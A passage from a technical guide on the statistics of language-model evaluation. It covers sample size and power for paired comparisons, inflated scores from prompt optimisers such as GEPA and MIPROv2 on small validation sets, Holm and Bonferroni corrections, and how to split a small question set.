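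A comparison can go wrong in two ways. If A and B are equally accurate, chance may still produce a significant gap. Requiring p below 0.05 sets the probability of this, the false-positive rate, at about 5%. If B is better, the test may miss it. Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when the true gap has a stated size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, and the minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap for which the test reaches it.

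Miller derives the number of questions from these two probabilities. Write SE for the standard error of the gap. A measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 SE. Across all the question sets that the experts might have written, the measured gap follows a bell curve centred on the true gap, d. About 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre, so power is 80% when that point sits exactly at the significance threshold:

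d − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, which gives d = 2.8 SE

The standard error is √(v/n), where v is the variance of the paired difference on a single question. Substituting this and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

If each method runs once, v is the share of discordant questions minus the squared gap. In the firm's test, 33 of the 150 questions were discordant, a share of 0.22. For a true gap of 6 points, v is 0.22 − 0.0036 = 0.2164, and n is about 470. Halving the gap to 3 points roughly quadruples n, to about 1,900. With 150 questions, the minimum detectable gap is about 10.5 points. At four attorney-hours per question, expanding the test from 150 questions to 470 would take about 1,280 more hours, and expanding it to 1,900 would take about 7,000.

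The figure of 10.5 points is different from the threshold for significance, which is 1.96 × 3.8, or about 7.4 points. A measured gap of 8 points would be significant on this set. But if the *true* gap were 7.4 points, half of all possible question sets would give a smaller measured gap, which would not be significant.

The value of d in the formula should be the smallest difference that would change the decision, chosen before seeing any results, as Jarmak (2026) recommends in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. She notes that calculating power from the measured gap is circular, since the result largely restates the p-value. If the firm thinks any gain under 3 points is worthless, it should set d to 3 points. Its 150 questions had only a 12% chance of detecting a gain of that size.

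About 1,900 questions would also let the firm reject a useless reranker. If the true gain is zero, a set of that size has an 80% chance of giving a 95% interval that lies entirely below +3 points. If the true gain is 1 point, it is only 2 points below +3, and the firm would need about 4,300 questions for the same chance.

### How often the methods disagree

The minimum detectable gap depends heavily on the share of discordant questions, as the table shows.

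| Questions | 10% discordant | 22% discordant (the firm's case) | 40% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 points | 12.6 points | 17.1 points |
| 150 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| 400 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

Two prompts for the same model might disagree on 10% of questions, while two unrelated models with scores near 60% might disagree on 40%. The required number of questions is calculated for independent questions. If questions share filings or statutes, that number has to be multiplied by the design effect for the gap, so a design effect of 1.5 would raise 470 questions to about 700.

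Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, compressed four models by storing each weight in 4 bits and measured the change in accuracy on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. The largest change was a loss of 3.2 points. This loss was above the minimum detectable gap if the two versions of that model disagreed on 5% of questions, which gives a gap of 2.8 points, but below it if they disagreed on 10%, which gives 4.0 points. The team had not kept the question-by-question results, so it could not tell how many questions were discordant or whether the loss was large enough to detect.

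Before a test, researchers need other data to estimate how often two models will agree. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) suggest using validation results. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the rate at which two models agreed on the validation questions had a correlation of 0.99 with their agreement rate on the test questions. Where the formula does not fit, they recommend simulating thousands of data sets with the assumed gap and agreement rate, running the planned significance test on each, and counting the significant results.

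"With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility" (Card et al., 2020) was an early warning that language benchmarks were too small to reliably detect the gains people claimed on them. The paper estimated minimum detectable gaps for the tasks in GLUE, then a standard collection, and compared them with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new best result.

| GLUE task | Test questions | Minimum detectable gap | Average claimed gain |
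|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |

WNLI is almost the same size as the public part of FinanceBench. Its minimum detectable gap is smaller than the firm's because the best model already scored 94.5%, which leaves few questions for a similar model to answer differently. That gap is still three times the average claimed gain. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of all the comparisons they collected had adequate power.

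Tables that list the smallest detectable gap for a given number of questions do not transfer easily between studies. *Music I Care About* (2026), a benchmark of how well models perceive music, gives a minimum detectable gap of 8 points for 150 questions and 2 points for 1,500. But each of its tests combined the results from ten random subsets of the stated size, so a firm with a single set of 150 questions should not expect the same sensitivity.

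### More questions or more runs

Averaging K runs lowers v because it divides each method's variance within questions by K. The next table shows how much five runs would help the firm, depending on how much of the original variance came from variation between runs.

| Share of variance from runs | Detectable gap with 150 questions, five runs | Questions needed for a 6-point gap, five runs |
|---|---|---|
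| None | 10.5 points | 470 |
| Half | 8.2 | 280 |
| Nearly all | 4.9 | 100 |

Wang's measurements, mostly on mathematics and programming, suggest that the lower rows are more typical when models run at normal temperatures. In a 198-question example from Miller, increasing the number of runs from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Miller also suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, because his formula gives 969 for detecting a gap of 3 points. That calculation assumes no run-to-run variance and a v of 0.11, half the firm's. With the run-to-run variance from his 198-question example and one run per model, detecting a 3-point gap would take about 3,900 questions.

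Zhou's formula for dividing a budget between questions and runs also works for comparisons. It then uses the variances of the gap and counts one run of both methods as one unit of the budget. Suppose half the variance comes from runs, adding a question uses 50 units, and the budget is 7,500 units. The formula gives √50, or about seven, runs per question.

| Runs of each method | Questions the budget buys | Minimum detectable gap |
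|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | 10.6 points |
| 3 | 142 | 8.9 |
| 7 | 132 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 107 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 75 | 10.6 |

Anywhere from three to twenty runs per question works nearly as well as seven. A single run gets too little information from each expensive question, while fifty runs use so much of the budget that the test set has too few questions.

If the questions already exist, as when someone tests on part of a large public benchmark, a new question costs about the same as another run and adds more precision. In Zhou's data, repeating runs was worthwhile only when a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Messing compared ways of allocating a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as dividing the calls between questions, prompt wordings and repeats according to their measured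 variances.

A short pilot can help set the balance. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements between runs of the same task to bound the error in a model's score, which allows narrower intervals when the runs mostly agree. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, these intervals were typically 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling with the same 1,100 outputs. They were for single models' scores, so the reduction could differ for the gap between two methods.

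Repeated runs cannot make up for a very small question set, however. Even with five runs of each prompt, Zhou's 99 problems were too few to reliably detect prompt effects below about 5 points. That figure implies a v of roughly 0.03, a seventh of the firm's, so the comparison was already unusually precise for a set of that size.

### Why significant gaps from small sets are too large

Suppose the reranker's true gain is 3 points. With a standard error of 3.8 points, only measured gaps above about 7.4 points are significant. Any significant result in B's favour would therefore overstate the gain by a factor of about 2.5 or more.

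The table shows, for several possible true gains, what would happen if many firms each ran the same test on a different set of 150 questions. The figures come from the bell-curve approximation.

| True gain of B | Chance of a significant result | Average measured gain when B wins significantly | Share of significant results that favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | 9.1 points | 23% |
| 3 points | 12% | 9.4 | 2% |
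| 6 points | 35% | 10.0 | under 0.1% |
| 10.5 points | 80% | 11.8 | practically none |

The average significant gain is between 9 and 12 points in every row, so its size is little help in telling whether the true gain is 1 point or 10. Card and colleagues use statisticians' terms for the two faults. A Type M error is an overestimate of an effect's magnitude, and a Type S error is an estimate with the wrong sign.

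The exaggeration comes from selecting the significant results. If every firm reported its result, significant or not, the average would be close to the true 3 points. But researchers are more likely to write up a method that wins clearly, and readers are more likely to remember it. Someone who sees only the successes sees inflated gains, even if each team calculated its p-value correctly. The confidence intervals from those successes are also centred too high.

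In Jarmak's own work, one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on five tasks, mostly because of a lead of 0.300 on a single task. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the lead on that task had disappeared.

### Prompts re-scored on larger test sets

Teams rarely enlarge their test sets and report results for both sizes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*. They first compared BudgetAPO, their program for improving prompts automatically with few model calls, with five other optimisers on test sets of 150 to 200 questions. For four of the tasks, they then scored the finished prompts on additional questions, without optimising them again. This raised the totals from 200 to 1,000 on three tasks and to 731 on the fourth.

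The median paired standard error fell from 2.13 points to 1.01, a factor of 2.1. This is close to the theoretical factor, which is √5, or about 2.2, for the three larger sets and 1.9 for the fourth.

| Task | BudgetAPO's margin over its strongest rival, 200 questions | Margin on the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several documents) | +11.63 points | +9.92 points |
| CollIE (text with exact constraints) | +2.50 | +1.46 |
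| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | −1.83 | −1.44 |
| StackEval (many instructions at once) | +0.70 | +0.64 |

All four margins moved towards zero, and BudgetAPO kept its rank on every task. The enlarged sets include the original 200 questions, so they understate how much the margins changed on the new ones. If the same method was the strongest rival both times, the margin on CollIE was about 1.1 points on the new questions alone, less than half the original figure.

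Four margins are too few to prove a general pattern, since all four would shrink one time in sixteen if each were equally likely to grow or shrink. The result is still what one would expect if the original margins were partly luck. The HotpotQA margin was clear with 200 questions and remained so. The other three are still less than twice the median standard error of a single comparison, so even the larger sets may not settle them. (Each margin averages three optimisation runs, which makes it somewhat more precise than a single comparison.)

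### When more questions do not help

In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues report results that seem to contradict the advice to add questions. They drew random subsets of different sizes from six benchmarks and found diminishing returns on some after about 1,000 questions. A subset of 300 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test, was less noisy than a full set of about 30,000 questions that a language model generated from Wikipedia articles.

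Heineman and colleagues measure a different kind of noise, which is how much a benchmark score varies as training continues. They score a model's last few checkpoints (copies saved during training) on the same questions and divide the standard deviation of those scores by their average. Because every checkpoint answers the same questions, the measure leaves out the uncertainty from which questions the experts happened to write. Heineman and colleagues note that a benchmark can have low statistical variability but high checkpoint noise, as BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, does.

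Checkpoint noise matters a great deal to a developer choosing training data. A firm comparing two pipelines around a finished model has no checkpoints to compare, and a low-noise set of 300 questions would not give it the precision of 30,000 independent questions.

The finding about quality does apply here. A subset of 16 MMLU subjects separated good models from bad ones more reliably, relative to checkpoint noise, than the full exam did. Half of the 20 subjects with wrong answer keys or other errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 least reliable subjects by this measure.

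The sample-size formula assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, but questions that are cheap to write may differ. Suppose the firm generates 150 easy questions that both methods always answer correctly. The set doubles to 300, but the gap falls from 6 points to 3, the share of discordant questions from 22% to 11%, and the standard error from 3.8 points to 1.9. The gap is still about 1.6 standard errors, so the larger set is no better at distinguishing the two methods.

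### When a small set is enough

A large gap can be detected with few questions. If B is right and A wrong on 25% of questions, and A is right and B wrong on 5%, the true gap is 20 points and the formula gives about 50 questions. If the gap is the same but 40% of questions are discordant, it gives about 70. The exact McNemar test requires a few more, as does a set in which many questions share a source.

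A 20-point gap is plausible between a model answering from memory and the same model given the right page. It is much less likely between two rerankers, partly because better passages do not always lead to better answers.

A small set may also be enough if someone only has to choose between two methods that cost the same. They need a good chance that the better method scores higher, but not a significant result. That chance reaches 80% when the true gap is 0.84 standard errors, compared with the 2.8 needed for detection. On the firm's 150 questions, 0.84 standard errors is about 3.2 points.

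*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured how often small subsets of a benchmark rank two models in the same order as the full benchmark. For models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method of choosing ten questions reproduced the full benchmark's order more than 65% of the time, while 500 random questions did so more than 90% of the time. Ranking models with similar scores reliably often took about 250 questions. With 25 questions, about half of the comparisons between models of the same size were unreliable.

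Some methods of picking informative questions did better than random choice on the smallest subsets, and with ten questions the best of them could rank models that were more than 4 points apart. By about 250 questions, random choice was competitive with these methods. They also need the results of many earlier models on the full benchmark, which a firm with a newly written question set does not have.

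## Choosing the best prompt or pipeline on a small validation set

In the firm's test, methods A and B each had a single version. In practice, a team tries several prompts, search settings and rerankers, and keeps whichever scores highest on its validation questions. The winner's score on those questions is usually too high, even if each candidate's score, taken alone, is right on average. The excess grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as questions are added.

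### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose a team writes ten equally accurate prompts and scores them all on the same 50 questions. Part of the error in each score is shared, because an easy set of questions raises all ten scores, and this doesn't affect which prompt wins. The rest is specific to each prompt, because some prompts happen to suit these particular questions. If any two prompts disagree on about 20% of the questions, the gap between their scores has a standard error of √(0.2/50), or 6.3 percentage points. Each prompt contributes half of the gap's variance, so the prompt-specific error is 6.3/√2, or about 4.5 points.

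The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the winning prompt will therefore appear to lead the average of the ten by about 1.54 × 4.5 = 6.9 points. Its true lead is zero, so the apparent lead would disappear on average on new questions.

The next table gives the winner's average apparent lead, in points, for other numbers of equally good candidates and other numbers of questions.

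| Candidates | 50 questions | 150 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

A comparison can be unfair if one method gets more tuning than the other. Suppose the firm had tried ten settings of the reranker on its 150 questions and reported the best as method B, but had tried only one version of method A. Even if all eleven versions were equally good, B would lead by about 4 points on average, two thirds of the gap the firm measured. McNemar's test would not correct for this, because it assumes the firm fixed both methods before looking at the results.

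Choosing the highest-scoring prompt is still sensible if the candidates really differ. Suppose the ten prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 50 questions, the winner's score will be about 8.3 points above the average, and 3²/(3² + 4.5²), or 31%, of that lead reflects higher true accuracy. The team therefore gains about 2.6 points by choosing the winner, and would overstate the gain if it reported 8.3.

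### How automatic optimisers search

Automatic prompt optimisers often write and test dozens of prompts in a single run. Two widely used ones are GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, *GEPA*, 2025) and MIPROv2, which grew out of MIPRO (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, 2024).

GEPA starts with a pool that contains only the original prompt. In each round, it takes a prompt from the pool and runs it on a few training questions (three in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments). It then shows the results, with feedback on what went wrong, to a language model, which writes a new version of the prompt. If the new version does better on the same questions, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on every validation question. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

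GEPA also uses the validation scores to choose which prompts to try to improve. It picks from the prompts that score best on at least one validation question, favoring those that score best on many. This keeps the search from getting stuck on a single prompt that did well early.

MIPRO first runs the pipeline on training questions and keeps successful runs as worked examples for the prompt, while a language model writes a list of candidate instructions. It then searches for the best combination of instructions and examples. At each step, it uses a statistical model to predict which combinations will score well, tests one on a small random batch of questions, and updates the predictions with the result. Periodically, it takes the combinations with the highest average batch scores and scores them on the full set. At the end, it returns the combination with the highest full-set score. In the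 original version, the full set is the training set.

A small validation set increases the overstatement in two ways. Each score is noisier, and each candidate takes fewer calls to score, so an optimiser with a fixed call budget can try more of them. Agrawal and colleagues used 300 validation questions on several tasks, and scoring candidates on them took most of GEPA's call budget. They suggest smaller validation sets to save calls. The extra candidates might include a better prompt, so whether a smaller set is worthwhile has to be measured.

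### Sixteen validation questions or 256

In the main experiments of *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, October 2026), small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model sees its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The program scores them on the validation set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. It uses the same validation questions in every round. Hu and Tang also held out 600 questions per task, which played no part in any choice.

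Their noise model splits a measured gain into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + candidate-specific error

The shared error is the luck of the current instruction on these questions, which affects the comparison with every new version equally. On fresh questions it averages zero. If the true gains have a standard deviation of s and the candidate-specific error is e, the best of K candidates overstates its gain by an average of

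κ × e² / √( s² + e² )

where κ is the average height of the highest of K draws, in standard deviations: 1.03 for four candidates and 1.54 for ten. With s = 0 and e = 4.5 points, this gives the 6.9 points of the invented example.

The overstatement grows when the program keeps only versions that seem to improve on the current one. Suppose a single new version is actually 4 points worse and the measured gain has a standard error of 4 points. The new version will still look better 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement is too high by 6.1 points on average, so the program records a 4-point loss as a gain of about 2 points.

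Most rewrites made things worse. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out questions, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace. With 16 validation questions, only 1% to 51% of the best-scoring rewrite's measured advantage over its round's average was real. Given the spread of true gains from the same runs, the noise model predicted this share to within 6 percentage points on average.

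The model was less accurate at predicting results from separate pilot runs. For instructions accepted in the first round, it predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 questions, and the observed average was 9.1. But it made large errors in both directions on individual tasks. It predicted 5.9 points on one task, where the result was 1.9, and 7.0 on another, where the result was 12.9.

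For their main test, Hu and Tang wrote down the hypotheses and the analysis before starting the runs. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school maths problems). Each figure below averages eight runs with greedy acceptance. The excess is the final validation score minus held-out accuracy, and the held-out gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction, both in points.

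| Model and task | Excess with 16 questions | 64 | 256 | Held-out gain with 16 questions | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 validation questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). When a stronger model wrote the new instructions, the score with 16 questions was still 14 to 22 points too high.

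The larger validation set also led to instructions that scored higher on TREC, by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, which is not a reliable improvement. On Banking77, no validation set size led to an average improvement. In all these cases, more validation questions make the reported score more reliable, but they help find a better prompt only if the search produces one.

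A team in a law firm or bank would probably start with a reasonably good prompt. Hu and Tang tested this by restarting a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that it had already improved. With 16 validation questions, the program reported average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77. The held-out gains were −1.5 and 0.2. With 256 questions it reported 6.0 and 3.6, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. (Half of the eight runs per setting were added after the first half's results were in, so this is weaker evidence than the planned test.)

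### The same test on GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang then ran both optimisers five times in each setting, starting from a one-sentence instruction. The GEPA results are for a budget of 2,250 calls, each scoring one prompt on one question. MIPROv2 chose among 16 instructions in 24 trials.

| Optimiser and task | Validation questions | Reported gain | Held-out gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
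| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| | 64 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 6.2 |
| | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 | −1.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 18.8 |
| | 64 | 11.2 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 6.6 |
| | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

GEPA's gain on held-out questions did not grow as the validation set got larger. With 16 validation questions, its budget allowed a pool of 91 prompts, compared with nine for 256 questions, and the wider search seems to have made up for the noisier scores. This supports Agrawal and colleagues' suggestion that a smaller validation set can save calls, as long as the validation score is not reported as the result. Their published gains were measured on separate test sets.

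MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same list of instructions whatever the size of the validation set, so the extra questions helped only by improving its choice. On TREC, the larger set doubled the held-out gain. With only 16 questions, many instructions can get the same score. In three of the ten runs with the small set, six to nine candidates tied for first place, and MIPROv2 kept the earliest, which was the original prompt.

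On GSM8K, the model already answered 95% of questions correctly before its prompt was optimized. When GEPA was run with 16 validation questions and 1,000 calls, the reported gain was 6.2 points, but the new prompt was actually 0.9 points worse than the original.

These tasks have short answers that a script can grade, and the models are small. The overstatement on legal or financial questions could be larger or smaller, depending on how many candidates the optimiser tries and how often they disagree.

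### Stricter acceptance rules

Stricter acceptance rules might help, since many accepted changes are harmful. Hu and Tang tested three. The first accepted a new instruction only if it passed McNemar's test. The second chose the best instruction on half of the validation questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third estimated an instruction's true gain from its measured gain and a pilot run's evidence about how often rewrites help, and accepted the instruction only if that estimate was positive.

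None of the other rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 validation questions, the pilot-based rule scored 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on held-out questions (p = 0.06), and confirming on the second half scored 1.6 points below (p = 0.19). The 95% interval for the pilot-based rule runs from −4.3 to +0.1 points, so any benefit is likely to be very small.

McNemar's test lowered accuracy much more on TREC, by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one. A one-sided test needs at least five discordant questions, all in favour of the new instruction, to reach significance. This rarely happens with 16 questions, so the test rejected nearly every change, including real improvements. Across eight runs with the larger model, it accepted only one change.

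The stricter rules did help with single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 fresh questions, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, and the pilot-based rule avoided this loss, mainly by accepting fewer changes. This benefit disappears over whole runs, possibly because reusing questions already makes greedy acceptance cautious. Once an instruction has scored high by luck, a new one must beat that score on the same questions, perhaps without the same luck. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, which blocks harmful changes but may also block good ones.

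Using fresh questions in every round would remove that barrier, but in the one setting where this was tested, the program accepted 33 changes instead of 16 and ended with a smaller gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence because the comparison had only three runs per version.

### A fresh check on 64 questions

A remedy that takes less computation is to leave the search unchanged and correct only the reported improvement. The team scores the original and final instructions on questions not used in the search, and reports the difference. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 validation questions, the program overstated the improvement by an average of 10.8 points. A check on 64 fresh questions removed this bias and required 128 extra model answers, a tenth of the number used in the search.

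Single estimates were still off by about 6 points (a root-mean-square error of 5.7, down from 15.5), and the average true gain in those runs was only 6.2 points. This error is ordinary noise from sampling questions. The firm's two methods would have almost the same standard error on 64 questions, 5.8 points. A fresh check of this size can show that a reported gain of 25 points is mostly luck, but it cannot distinguish a true gain of 3 points from no gain.

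Hu and Tang also tried a correction that needs no new questions. It uses the validation results to estimate how much of each winner's lead was luck, and shrinks the lead by that amount. This removed most of the average bias, but individual estimates were off by about 11 points, because the correction cannot detect luck that all the candidates share.

### Variation between optimiser runs

*When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much GEPA's results vary from run to run. The measurement is part of an audit of GEPA's optional merge step, which combines two prompts descended from the same ancestor. Agrawal and colleagues had found that merging raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 1.1 points and lowered Qwen3 8B's by 2.5.

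Zhao and colleagues ran GEPA without merging up to three times on each task and scored each final prompt on 300 test questions. The standard deviations between runs, in points, were:

| Task | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions over several documents) | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions over several documents) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| HoVer (fact checking) | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

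On the noisier tasks, the standard deviation across three runs was about 3 to 5 points, larger than either of the average effects of merging, though three runs give only a rough estimate. Variation between reruns of one fixed prompt probably accounts for only part of this. If answers varied as much as method A's in the invented example, reruns on 300 questions would produce a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

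In single runs, three merge settings scored more than 20 points below the version without merging. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the low-scoring Qwen runs with other random seeds, the scores were within a few points of that version's score.

A firm that wants to know which of two finished prompts is better can ignore this variation and test the two prompts. But showing that one optimiser is better than another requires several runs of each, because with a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the difference between single runs of two equally good optimisers has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, however many test questions there are.

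The audit also examined whether good validation scores predict good test scores. For each task and model, Zhao and colleagues took the best prompt from each of ten GEPA configurations and correlated the prompts' validation and test scores. The correlation was 0.98 or higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA (another set of questions over several documents) but about zero on IFBench. One or two very bad prompts that failed on both sets may explain much of the high correlation. The correlation on IFBench may be near zero because Agrawal and colleagues drew its validation questions from a different collection, so that the test would contain unfamiliar kinds of instruction. Adding more validation questions will not make the choice of prompt reliable if they differ from the questions that matter.

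### Many comparisons in one table

A results table that compares ten new methods with a baseline has ten chances of a false positive. If all ten methods are exactly as accurate as the baseline and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one test gives p below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. The Holm correction gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences:

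1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by the number of tests m, the next by m − 1, and so on.
3. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match.
4. Count a result as significant if its adjusted value is below 0.05.

Suppose the firm compares four new pipelines with its current one.

| Pipeline | Original p | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
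| C | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| D | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| E | 0.030 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| F | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

Two differences are significant under Holm's correction and one under Bonferroni's. Holm's multipliers are smaller, but they still keep the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. To see why, suppose k of the methods are truly no different from the baseline. When the procedure reaches the smallest p-value among those k, at least k tests remain, so it multiplies that p-value by at least k. A false positive therefore requires one of the k p-values to be below 0.05/k, and the probability of that is at most 5%. This holds even if the tests are not independent, which matters here because all the methods answer the same questions.

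With ten comparisons, the correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.005, which raises the gap needed for significance from 1.96 to 2.8 standard errors. On the firm's 150 questions, that is an increase from 7.4 to 10.7 percentage points.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* shows why both held-out questions and corrections are necessary. In the paper, three copies of a language model discuss whether a document supports a claim and then vote. A GEPA-style search rewrote their prompts, using 24 examples as its development set. Two of the rewritten versions each got one more of these examples right than the original prompts did. On 120 held-out examples, one of these versions got 71 right and the other 61, a difference of 8.3 percentage points, while the original prompts got 64.

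The better version corrected seven of the original's errors and introduced none (p = 0.016). But it was one of seven alternatives, and multiplying the p-value by seven to correct for this gives 0.11. A replication on 120 examples found a gain of 5 points (p = 0.03). If the replication tested only this version, its result is the better evidence because it needs no correction for the other six. However, repeated runs of the original prompts differed by about 3.3 points.

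The number of comparisons to correct for can also be a matter of judgement. The better rewrite succeeded on every held-out example that the rewrite scoring 61 points got right, and on ten more, so p is 0.002. The seven rewrites form 21 pairs, and multiplying p by 21 gives 0.04. Including the original makes 28 pairs and raises the result to 0.055, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Researchers should therefore decide which comparisons count before they see the scores, as Hu and Tang did for their main hypotheses.

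A correction also has to account for every prompt that was tried. If a team tried 30 prompts and reports only five, correcting for five comparisons is not enough. Holm's correction limits false positives but does not lower the winner's inflated score, so the winning prompt still needs to be tested on new questions.

### When everyone uses the same benchmark

Public benchmarks can produce the same bias across a whole field. Suppose 50 teams each test one pipeline on the same 150 public questions, and all 50 pipelines are equally good. The top-scoring pipeline will score about 5.8 points above the average, even though no team tuned on the test questions. Other teams then mistake this lead for progress and copy the winning design.

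Later teams then learn from the published scores, so the benchmark gradually becomes a validation set. Hu and Tang's experiment gives some idea of how this bias grows. With 16 questions, the current instruction's excess score was 7.6 points higher than the starting instruction's in the first three rounds and 13.6 points higher in rounds 11 to 20. With 64 questions the gap reached 7.2 points, and with 256 only 1.7. A benchmark of 150 questions falls between the last two sizes.

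Research teams, unlike an automatic loop, often switch to a much stronger language model, and a real improvement of 20 points far exceeds a bias of 5. The bias is most serious for small gains from new prompts or retrieval settings. Organisers can limit it by keeping the test questions secret and restricting the number of submissions, or by updating the displayed best score only when a new entry beats it by a clear margin.

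### Splitting 150 questions

When a team has only 150 questions, each one it puts in the test set leaves one fewer for choosing a prompt. The next table shows this trade-off for ten prompts whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, assuming that the results of any two differ on about 20% of questions. The real gain is the chosen prompt's average true advantage in accuracy over one picked at random from the ten. The last column gives the standard error of the difference in accuracy between the chosen prompt and another prompt on the test questions.

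| Validation questions | Test questions | Real gain from choosing (points) | Standard error of the test gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 120 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 75 | 75 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 150 | 0 | 3.5 | no test |

A team that only needs a good prompt should use all 150 questions to choose it, and should not report the winning prompt's score on those questions as its accuracy. A team that has to report how well the system works also needs a test set, and setting those questions aside lowers the chosen prompt's true accuracy by about a point. No split in the table leaves enough test questions to confirm a gain of 3 points.

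Optimisers such as GEPA need a third group of examples, for training (Susnjak, 2026, *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows*). *Bad Genius* divided FinanceBench among even more stages, which left 45 questions for its final test. At 60% accuracy, the standard error on a test of that size is 7.3 percentage points.

Questions about the same filing or statute should all go in either the validation set or the test set. Otherwise, a prompt that suits one company's unusual tables will do well on the test set for the same reason that it won on the validation set. Duplicates cause a similar problem. Hu and Tang found 12 TREC questions with identical text in both the held-out set and the pool from which they drew the other questions, although removing these duplicates changed none of the main conclusions.

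Cross-validation uses every question for both choosing and testing. The firm divides its 150 questions into five groups of 30. For each group, it chooses the best prompt on the other 120 questions and scores that prompt on the 30 left out. It then averages the five test scores. In the example above, choosing on 120 questions gives a real gain of 3.3 points, and the test scores cover all 150 questions, so the standard error of the gap falls to roughly 3.7 points. The firm then makes its final choice using all 150 questions.

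The average describes the whole selection procedure rather than a single prompt, because the five rounds may pick different prompts. It slightly underestimates the accuracy of the final choice, which uses more questions than any round did. Any two rounds share most of their validation questions, so the five results are not fully independent and a simple standard error may be somewhat too small.

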